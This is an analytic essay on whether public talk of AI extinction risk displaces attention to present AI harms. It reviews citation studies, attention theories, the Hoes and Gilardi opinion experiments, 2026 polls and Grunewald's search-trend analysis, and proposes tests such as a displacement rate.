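Hostility, separation and displacement (one group gaining at the other's expense) are different things, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Heart surgeons and eye surgeons rarely write papers together, but nobody concludes that they dislike each other. Two charities on excellent terms can apply for the same grant, and one will lose. Two groups that detest each other may have different donors, so that neither loses anything when the other grows.

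Aaronson's remark describes hostility, while the figures of 95.4% and 83.1% measure separation. Hostility can rise while separation falls, because an angry paper about the other field gets a high engagement score. If the quarrel spread further into the journals, the share of disengaged papers would fall. Neither study tracked whether money, jobs or lawmakers' time moved from one community to the other. The number of papers each field publishes over time is more relevant to that question than who cites or insults whom.

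The two studies may well understate the hostility. Most of the harsh remarks quoted here come from talks, debates, interviews and social media, where no reviewer asks the speaker to tone them down. Torres wrote in June 2023 that Gebru frequently mentioned TESCREAL on social media and that the Financial Times had already picked up the word. The TESCREAL paper came out ten months later in First Monday, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who commented on their draft because they thought the subject was too sensitive.

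Leaving out online argument may also distort the comparison between the two sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss writing on social media and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers do much of their arguing. An ethics researcher who is angry with the safety community may write a conference paper, while an equally angry safety researcher may write a forum post. That could explain part of the fourfold difference in confrontation, but probably not all, since Häggström also found that calls for the other side to be quiet came mostly from the ethics community.

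Social media, by contrast, can make the quarrel look more widespread than it is, because a few people can post about it every day while the thousands who never think about it don't post about it at all. Nobody seems to have counted posts the way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers, so it is unclear how many people in either community share the contempt that Aaronson described.

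## What would count as evidence of displacement

The claim of displacement is causal, and people have asserted or denied it for a decade, usually without saying what evidence would change their minds.

### The argument, premise by premise

The distraction claim mostly appears in interviews and opinion pieces, which rarely spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument from several such pieces, including Nature's editorial of June 2023:

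1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. Politicians focus their legislative proposals on what AI might do in the future.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
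3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Both premises are empirical, even the second, which may look like a matter of definition. Whether extra investment in AI leaves less time for addressing bias depends on what investors and legislators do. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

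They doubt most of the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. Google's chief executive called Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so companies evidently respond to present harms. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

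On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept there may be trade-offs. For example, people worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while people worried about extinction may think this would achieve little. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

That is a reasonable verdict on the argument they reconstructed, but the distraction claim does not depend on every part of that argument. Calo argued only that time and money are finite, so a new priority takes them from something else, and Richards and colleagues argued the same. Their version could be true even if executives had no influence and investment had never grown. Newsom's signatures show only that present harms received some attention, and those harms might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

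Much of the data behind the verdict comes from an informal forum post written in 2023 by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. Swoboda and colleagues cite it three times: to suggest that attention to existential risk can increase attention to other risks, to show that policymakers and the public have not ignored present harms, and to show that interest in AI ethics and funding for it have held up. Grunewald called each piece of his evidence weak on its own. The paper by Swoboda and colleagues later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*, but its data on searches and grants come from his post, so the two sources are not independent evidence on those points.

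### Shares, levels and the missing comparison

A little algebra shows what the distraction claim has to assume. Let E be the attention that goes to present harms, S the attention that goes to catastrophic risk, and O the attention that goes to everything else. The total, T, is

T = E + S + O

which can be rearranged as

E = (T − O) − S

An increase in attention to AI safety must reduce attention to AI ethics by the same amount only if the combined attention to the two is fixed. That combined attention equals total attention minus attention to all other topics.

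Even when total attention is fixed, more attention to catastrophe need not mean less for present harms. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a week: ten about present harms from AI, five about AI catastrophe and 85 about other subjects. If the five catastrophe stories become ten, the editor could drop five about house prices and leave coverage of present harms unchanged. The editor could also drop eight stories on other subjects and add three about deepfakes, which would increase coverage of present harms too. E + S is close to fixed only where somebody sets aside an amount for AI in advance.

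Most cases probably fall somewhere between strict rivalry and no rivalry at all. The displacement rate measures where:

displacement rate = (actual E − counterfactual E) ÷ growth of S

The counterfactual E is what present harms would have received if S had not grown. A rate of −1 means present harms received one unit less for every extra unit that went to catastrophic risk. A rate of 0 means the extra units made no difference to present harms, and a positive rate means spillover. Swapping E and S tests the reverse distraction claim.

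Suppose that a legislature doubles the number of hearings it holds on AI (the figures are invented).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings on present harms | 14 | 22 |
| Hearings on catastrophe | 6 | 18 |
| All hearings on AI | 20 | 40 |
| Present-harm share | 70% | 55% |

The share of hearings on present harms fell from 70% to 55%, while the number rose from 14 to 22. Someone who believes the distraction claim will cite the fall in share, and someone who rejects it will cite the rise in number. Both figures are correct, but neither shows whether displacement happened.

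The number of hearings on catastrophe grew by 12. If the legislature would otherwise have held 28 hearings on present harms, the displacement rate is (22 − 28) ÷ 12, or −0.5, so every two extra hearings on catastrophe displaced one on present harms. If it would have held only 20, the rate is (22 − 20) ÷ 12, or about +0.17, so present harms gained roughly one hearing for every six added on catastrophe.

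Each side's argument depends on an assumption about how many hearings there would have been without talk of extinction. Present harms would have received 28 hearings (70% of 40) if hearings on AI had doubled anyway and the mix had stayed the same. Anyone who treats the fall in share as a loss from 28 to 22 is assuming both. The rise in the number of hearings on present harms rules out a loss only if the legislature would otherwise have held 22 or fewer. In the years after ChatGPT, a legislature would surely have held more hearings on AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction, but some hearings probably took place only because people were alarmed.

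The rate also depends on how one counts hearings that deal with both concerns. Suppose four of the 18 hearings on catastrophe spent half their time on present harms. Counting by time gives 24 hearings on present harms and 16 on catastrophe, and with a counterfactual of 28 the rate becomes −4 ÷ 10, or −0.4. Anyone using the formula should choose a counting rule before looking at the data, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

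### Theories of limited attention

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, models public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media, each of which has a finite carrying capacity. A problem needs sustained drama to stay in view. Most problems never attract wide attention, as Big Think notes in a summary of the model.

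Extinction has an obvious advantage when problems compete on drama. But the arenas are also linked, so attention in one can increase attention in another. A hearing produces news stories, which may lead to another hearing. As with the argument by Richards and colleagues, limited capacity alone does not determine which subject loses attention. The model gives more support to the distraction claim where it describes successive definitions of a problem. If the public has room for only one answer to the question "What is wrong with AI?", bias and extinction compete more directly than bias and an unrelated problem such as house prices.

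In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Zhu (1992) made the stronger claim that every issue that joins the public agenda takes attention away from others. An American evening newscast ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements and had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times usually had seven or eight. Cable channels had increased the amount of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered. The audience's attention was the tightest limit. People named four or five important problems on average, even when pollsters let them name as many as they liked.

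Zhu turned this into an equation. With only two issues, it is

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

P is the share of the public that considers an issue the country's most important problem, and M is the amount of news about it. Q and N are the same quantities for the rival issue, and b and c measure how strongly news moves people. The first term represents people won over from the rival issue by news about this one, and the second represents people this issue loses. With P as concern about present harms and N as news about extinction, c would be above zero if the distraction claim were true.

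He tested the model on three issues that dominated American polls between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. He compared 16 polls with 48 weeks of front pages and evening news. The deficit and the war competed as he expected. News about the deficit drew people's attention away from the war around the government shutdown in October 1990, and news about the war drew their attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached.

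The recession was an exception, as news about the deficit or the war made people more concerned about it, probably because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu still called competition the norm because four of the six relationships he estimated had the predicted sign, but two of those four were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He also cited research in which news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases either did not interact or reinforced one another.

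Zhu's measure also made competition more likely to appear. If people can name only one "most important problem", an issue can gain supporters only when another answer loses them, even if nobody has become less worried about anything. The model let people move only among the three issues, an assumption Zhu called unrealistic.

His finding about the recession is the most useful for the dispute over AI. The recession gained attention from news about competing issues because journalists explained how one problem would make the other worse. A report on losing control of AI might also draw attention to deepfakes if it described how a machine could use them to deceive people. A report that mentioned only superintelligence would give readers no reason to think about deepfakes.

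### Worry about COVID-19 and climate change

The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea of limited capacity to emotion. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people worry less about one threat as another becomes more prominent. Researchers had found signs of this after the 2008 recession, when doubts about climate change grew. The pandemic was a much larger test, because a frightening new threat reached almost everyone within a few weeks.

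Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more likely to believe that climate change was real and caused by humans.

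The researchers then made people choose which of the two was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom's future, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world's, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% climate change. These answers show how people ranked the two threats, but not whether worry had moved from one to the other, because nobody could have ranked them in 2019.

The share of tweets mentioning climate, by contrast, fell by more than half. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145% of tweets with a British location contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, only 0.064% did, while 1.5% contained "covid". If people sent more tweets during lockdown, the number about climate will have fallen by less than the share did. Even so, people seem to have talked much less about climate change while remaining almost as worried about it.

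*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses* (2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. The results support the hypothesis of a finite pool of attention, but not that of a finite pool of worry.

Other results favour the original hypothesis. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study which found that, from 2019 to 2021, tweets about climate change became less negative and contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. But tone is an indirect measure of worry, and different people may have been tweeting about climate change during the pandemic than before it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people, mentions evidence that worry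 about climate change also falls during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed.

The British survey has the same gap as the hearings example. The pandemic affected everyone, so no comparison group could show what people would have thought without it. Youth climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a legal commitment to net-zero emissions all fell between the two surveys and might have raised concern if the pandemic had not held it down. Evensen and colleagues found that people who had heard about several such events did not change their views significantly more than people who had not, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

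They also suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people. Far fewer people have spent twenty years worrying about biased hiring software, so concern about it may be easier to displace. But warnings about superintelligence do not close schools or fill hospitals, so they should take up much less attention than a pandemic did.

If AI follows the same pattern, a survey that finds people still worried about discrimination would not show that journalists or legislators still spend as much time on it, so concern and attention need to be tested separately.

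### Tests for each kind of scarcity

The following tests are all feasible with existing methods and mostly public records.

| What is scarce | Test | Supports displacement | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Give randomly chosen people an article about extinction, then make them divide a budget | They give present harms less than a control group does | They give present harms at least as much and take the money from other causes |
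| News coverage | Count stories before and after a sudden event that concerns only catastrophe | Stories about present harms fall below the forecast and do not catch up later | Stories about present harms match or exceed the forecast |
| Money | Compare funders that start giving to AI safety with similar funders that do not | Their grants for present harms fall behind | Their grants for present harms keep pace |
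| Researchers | Follow the same people's publications over several years | Ethics researchers move to safety and nobody replaces them | Safety recruits come from other fields, or ethics keeps growing as fast as expected |
| Lawmakers' time | Compare successive drafts of bills, together with timetables and minutes | Present-harm clauses disappear to make room for clauses on catastrophe | Both kinds of clause advance, or present-harm clauses fail for unrelated reasons |

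An experiment on public opinion assigns people at random to what they read, so the control group shows what the others would have thought without the reading. But the result also depends on the question. If people rate each concern separately, both ratings can rise, and the experiment may miss a change in priorities. If they have to choose between bias and extinction, the question itself makes any gain for one a loss for the other. It would be better to ask them to divide an imaginary $100 million among bias, extinction, hospitals and schools. The published experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, to which Narayanan was responding, are worth reading with these differences in mind.

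To test for displacement in news coverage, a researcher needs an event that suddenly draws attention to catastrophe without also giving journalists a reason to write about present harms. The release of ChatGPT doesn't qualify because it made people think about both. The open letter of March 2023 is hard to use because it came so soon after GPT-4. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a better candidate because probably few people outside the company expected it, although OpenAI's call for national safety rules followed a day later.

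The researcher would forecast the number of stories about present harms from the preceding months and compare the forecast with what newspapers printed. A dip lasting a few days would not be enough to show displacement, because editors may have held stories until the following week. Counting stories about an unrelated technology, such as electric cars, would also help. If those fell just as much, the big news story about catastrophe displaced other coverage in general rather than coverage of present harms in particular.

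Researchers can calculate the displacement rate directly from grant records. Suppose a group of foundations gives $10 million a year to work on present harms and then starts a $4 million programme on AI safety. Two years later its grants for present harms have fallen to $9 million, while those of similar foundations with no safety programme have risen from $10 million to $12 million. If the first group's grants would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the rate is (9 − 12) ÷ 4, or −0.75. Comparing the group only with its own past would give −0.25.

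The reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the two groups match. Foundations that take up AI safety may already have been losing interest in discrimination. Grants also last several years, so a change in priorities may not appear in payments until long after the decision.

The movement of researchers is harder to interpret, because a new doctoral student has no earlier record to compare with. For established ethics researchers, one could check whether those who begin writing about safety then publish less on ethics than similar researchers who do not. There would probably be enough people to study, since Roytburg and Miller found that half the researchers in their network have a mixed record. But a fairness researcher who starts testing chatbots for harmful answers might count as having left ethics, although her subject has hardly changed.

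Drafts of laws can be better evidence than a count of bills, because one statute may matter more than 20 minor ones. If a committee deleted a clause on hiring software in the same week that it added one on dangerous capabilities, the new clause might have displaced the old one, or the committee might have been responding to months of lobbying by employers. Minutes, amendments and interviews with staff can help distinguish these cases. The best evidence would be a record of legislators saying that they had time or votes for only one of the two.

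A study that finds no significant effect in any of these areas does not necessarily refute the distraction claim. If its best estimate of the displacement rate is 0 but its data are compatible with anything from −0.6 to +0.6, it cannot rule out the −0.5 in the hearings example, where present harms lost six hearings. To refute the claim for a particular resource, a study would need to be precise enough to rule out any loss large enough to matter, and the researchers should specify beforehand how large a loss would matter.

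## Evidence from opinion experiments, searches and news

Public concern is the easiest thing AI ethics and AI safety might compete for to study by experiment, because researchers can randomly assign what people read. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), report three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice.

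Each time, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate dangers such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

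Participants in the first study then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure that Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later realised that this wording might mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it is, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three ratings.

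Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance. They listed 69 across the three studies, including the distraction claim in each.

### What the headlines changed

The paper reports these effects of the extinction headlines on the three ratings. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
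|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risk: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
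| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. With 69 hypotheses, a few results would look impressive by chance, so the adjusted figure accounts for the number of tests. Researchers usually want the adjusted figure to be below 0.05.

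People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it. Their ratings of present harms also rose slightly in six of the seven estimates, though only the increase in Study 1 is significant after adjustment. The capability ratings give a displacement rate of about +0.6 in Study 1 (0.18 ÷ 0.28) and a little under +0.5 on either scale in Study 3. These positive rates would indicate spillover, but the readers had not necessarily become more worried about bias. After reading that machines might take over, they may have concluded that AI is powerful and therefore more capable of anything, including discrimination.

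The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction claim. It fits Meredith Whittaker's version of the claim, in her complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, that talk of extinction makes present harms seem less serious. The same readers rated present harms as more likely, so they may have thought that biased software was common but mattered less than they had assumed.

The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The adjustment reduces the risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, but Hoes and Gilardi mainly conclude that an effect is absent, and a stricter threshold makes that conclusion easier to reach. Without the adjustment, the fall in impact would be clearly significant, though the rise in likelihood would also be significant.

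Study 3 is the better evidence because it was larger and Hoes and Gilardi designed it partly to check the earlier results. In that study, the rated impact of present harms rose by 0.11. The p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, but hardly with a fall of 0.42.

The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might help explain the gap, but the paper's main text does not give separate results for the two countries. Giving both studies equal weight yields an estimated fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small.

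In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the result "rather definitive" and thought the extinction headlines had clearly increased concern about present harms. The adjusted figures support such an increase only in Study 1.

### Rating a concern and giving it priority

A participant could give both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, so the ratings show only whether people became less worried about present harms, and people mostly did not. The ratings do not show whether people would have moved money, votes or time from one concern to the other.

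Hoes and Gilardi collected some data on priorities in their first two studies. Participants ranked outcomes by impact, were asked about the importance of other societal issues, and were offered a petition for responsible AI development. The rankings would be a stricter test than the ratings, and the question about other issues could show whether AI extinction takes concern away from subjects such as climate change, as Richards and colleagues feared. The main text lists these measures but gives no results for them.

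The ratings are also hard to interpret because participants rated extinction as less likely than present harms but roughly equal in impact. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software, so a ten-point scale probably hides most of the difference. Mowshowitz made a related objection to the claim that people are "much more concerned" with present harms. He thought the ratings showed only that people considered extinction less likely.

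The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the people who read about extinction measures the effect of an extra story. Critics usually worry that a story about extinction replaces one about bias. Testing that would mean comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about present harms. Every study included both groups, and Hoes and Gilardi have published the data, but the main text gives no separate estimate of the difference.

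The reverse claim, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk, has the same gap. Hoes and Gilardi plot each group's average rating of each risk in Study 3, including how people who read about present harms rated extinction, but they don't report a test of that effect. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a result in one direction doesn't establish the other, and suggested that people who think bias is the real problem with AI might draw money and talent away from alignment research.

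Participants read five headlines, which takes only a minute or two, and answered the questions in the same session. Most people see such warnings over months, from sources they trust or distrust. Random assignment made the comparison between groups fair, but it didn't make the participants representative of the country. They came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but people who fill in online surveys may know more about AI than average.

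Another reader of the post suspected that the result held only for people with a superficial interest in AI, since committed members of either camp often dismiss the other. An experiment on the general public provides little evidence about committed members, or about legislators and foundation staff, who make most of the decisions the two communities argue over. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals, but regards the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

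Hoes was more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

### A small survey and a public lecture

In 2023 a student on an AI safety course surveyed 82 people, asking some to think about AI safety before they answered questions about bias and the others to take the subjects in the opposite order. People who had thought about safety first did not consider bias less significant, and they were no less willing to support policies or research funding to address it. The survey was also a rare test of the reverse claim, that attention to bias distracts from safety, and the same held in that direction.

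The only significant effect was spillover. People who had answered questions about safety first gave more support to policies against bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry somewhat more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). But a general distrust of technology could produce that correlation even if neither concern affected the other.

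The survey is weak evidence because it was small. If half the participants saw each version, there were 41 people in each group, and the student would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). That is a large effect for a few questions to have. There were also six comparisons, from three measures in two directions. If they were independent and the order made no difference, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time.

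*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much longer exposure. In March 2026, Nate Soares argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

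Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the subject before, and none of them lowered their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

An hour of argument can evidently change newcomers' views a lot, though this audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the speaker helped to write the study. Kestin and Soares did not ask about present harms. A question about hiring software, for example, would have shown whether concern about it fell as estimates of extinction risk rose. Even without a control group, this would have tested the distraction claim on people who had heard the full case for extinction risk.

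### Polls in 2026

Warnings about AI intensified in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Polls have no control group, but they can show whether concern about present harms fell at the same time. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

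In that poll, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. The sample was 1,277 people, so chance could account for the rise, but there is no sign of a fall. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% thought that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. These questions are the closest pollsters came to asking about present harms both before and after the surge, but they are very general. Someone newly frightened of extinction might well say that AI is bad for society, which could hide a decline in concern about bias.

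Fear of extinction was widespread by then. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll, taken from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

Concern about jobs had been growing over the same years. In a Gallup survey (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports a rise from 64% in 2024 to 71% on a similar question from the Pew Research Center. These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people can worry about only one thing AI might do. A weaker version could still be true, because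 fear of losing jobs might have grown even faster without the warnings.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This difference could help test whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms such as discrimination or surveillance. If it does, concern about those harms should have grown more slowly among liberals than among conservatives, unless something else affected the two groups differently. The test would require answers to the same questions about present harms in both years.

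Pollsters get different answers when people have to choose. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others. But harm by people includes more than present harm. It would cover a terrorist who used AI to create a virus as well as someone who made a deepfake of a neighbour.

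Some earlier questions separate the two concerns better, though not perfectly. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans worried that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who worried about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. The questions covered all technology, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. In YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people in several Western countries named the three most likely causes of human extinction. Only 9% to 16% included AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

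Americans also ranked AI's effects on institutions high among their fears before the September warnings. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual survey of fears, conducted in the spring, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. When Marketplace's correspondent went through these results on the radio, the conversation moved within a sentence or two from elections to the presenter's joke about "AI destroying the world".

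AI researchers seem no more preoccupied with extinction than the public is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of AI researchers described their worries in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, and it did not make the top ten concerns. An open question measures priorities better than a set of ratings, because most people name only one or two things. But a single survey cannot show whether worry about extinction has displaced other concerns.

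Even firm evidence that the public still worries about present harms would be a poor guide to policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the subject low when polled about it alongside other political issues. On issues that few voters put first, elites and institutions influence government policy more than public opinion does. One coalition of advocates could therefore still displace another, which Narayanan distinguished from a change in individual opinion.

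### What people searched for in 2023

Searches measure attention more directly than ratings do, because people look up only what interests them at the time. In a 2023 forum post, Grunewald examined Google searches before, during and after the spring when the extinction warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues took much of their data from this post.

He looked at five ethics advocates (Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Meredith Whittaker) and five organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Interest in them stayed about the same or rose during and after the warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics", "lethal autonomous weapons" and "copyright" had grown since the spring. Interest in existential risk fell after its peak.

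ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, however, so searches for bias and extinction could have risen together even if one was holding the other back. Grunewald tried to remove this common cause with a simple model, which can be written as two equations:

Y = a + bX + cA + e

X = d + gA + u

Y is search interest in a present-harm topic, X is interest in existential risk from AI, and A is interest in AI generally. e and u stand for everything else that affects Y and X. Grunewald wanted to estimate b, the effect of X on Y. A negative b would mean displacement, and a positive b would mean spillover. The model in effect compares periods when people were equally interested in AI but differed in their interest in existential risk.

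This gives the true effect only if e and u are independent, which means that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. That assumption is doubtful. A televised Senate hearing on both deepfakes and extinction would raise both kinds of search, and the model would wrongly show spillover. If students search for "algorithmic bias" mainly in term time, those searches would have fallen after the statement on extinction came out on 30 May, because many students were finishing for the summer. That fall could wrongly appear in the model as displacement.

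Most of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero. The main exceptions had opposite signs. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright (95% interval −0.4 to −0.1) and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5). A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from an average week to one with more searches than about 62% of weeks, so neither effect is large.

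The copyright result looks like displacement, but Grunewald considers it fairly uninformative because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. "Algorithmic Justice League" is a much more specific search term, but people may have looked up the organisation because its members were on television arguing about extinction.

As a check, Grunewald ran the model on people known for their work on AI safety, whose names should attract more searches when existential risk is in the news. The estimates were 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark, 0.1 for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano, a less famous safety researcher. Most were positive, as expected, but the model can detect little. If increased interest in extinction raised searches for Yudkowsky by only a tenth of a standard deviation, a real loss of interest in algorithmic bias could easily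 be too small to detect.

Grunewald also counted followers on Twitter (now X). People who work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of warnings as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained many followers suddenly around that time or shortly afterwards. This is weak evidence against Steven Byrnes's suggestion that the two sides' advocates compete for status, since the critics' audience grew while the people they criticised were in the news.

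All three had criticised the warnings, however, and replying to a famous scientist is a good way to attract readers. New followers may have come for the case against Hinton's warnings about extinction, whether or not they then took an interest in Whittaker's views on workplace surveillance. People who searched for an advocate's name may have had the same motive. Still, the counts show that talk of extinction did not make the best-known ethics advocates invisible in 2023, which was a reasonable fear at the time.

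Search interest in most of the topics was higher after the warnings than between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, but Grunewald saw several possible explanations. Attention to existential risk might not affect interest in the other topics, its effect might have ended when people lost interest in existential risk, or it might have slowed the other topics' growth without stopping it. His data also end in 2023, when the wave of interest had lasted only a few months.

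### News coverage

Critics often make the distraction claim about the press, where the evidence is thinnest. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) asserts that the idea of AI ending humanity within a decade "has monopolized public discourse", so that people may be ignoring more ordinary concerns such as jobs, but it offers no count of stories. The rest of the article is about jobs, the concern it says people may be ignoring, and cites new Gallup and Pew figures on it.

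No available count of news stories from September 2026 shows whether coverage of present harms fell, held steady or grew. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. This shows how far that story reached, but the same people could also have read about present harms such as deepfakes.

Research on news content usually doesn't test whether coverage of existential risk displaces coverage of other AI harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines about AI, by Roe and Perkins, as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up themes of existential risk. If most frightening stories are about extinction, critics can fairly complain about sensationalism, but that would not show whether stories about bias, surveillance or lost jobs had become rarer.

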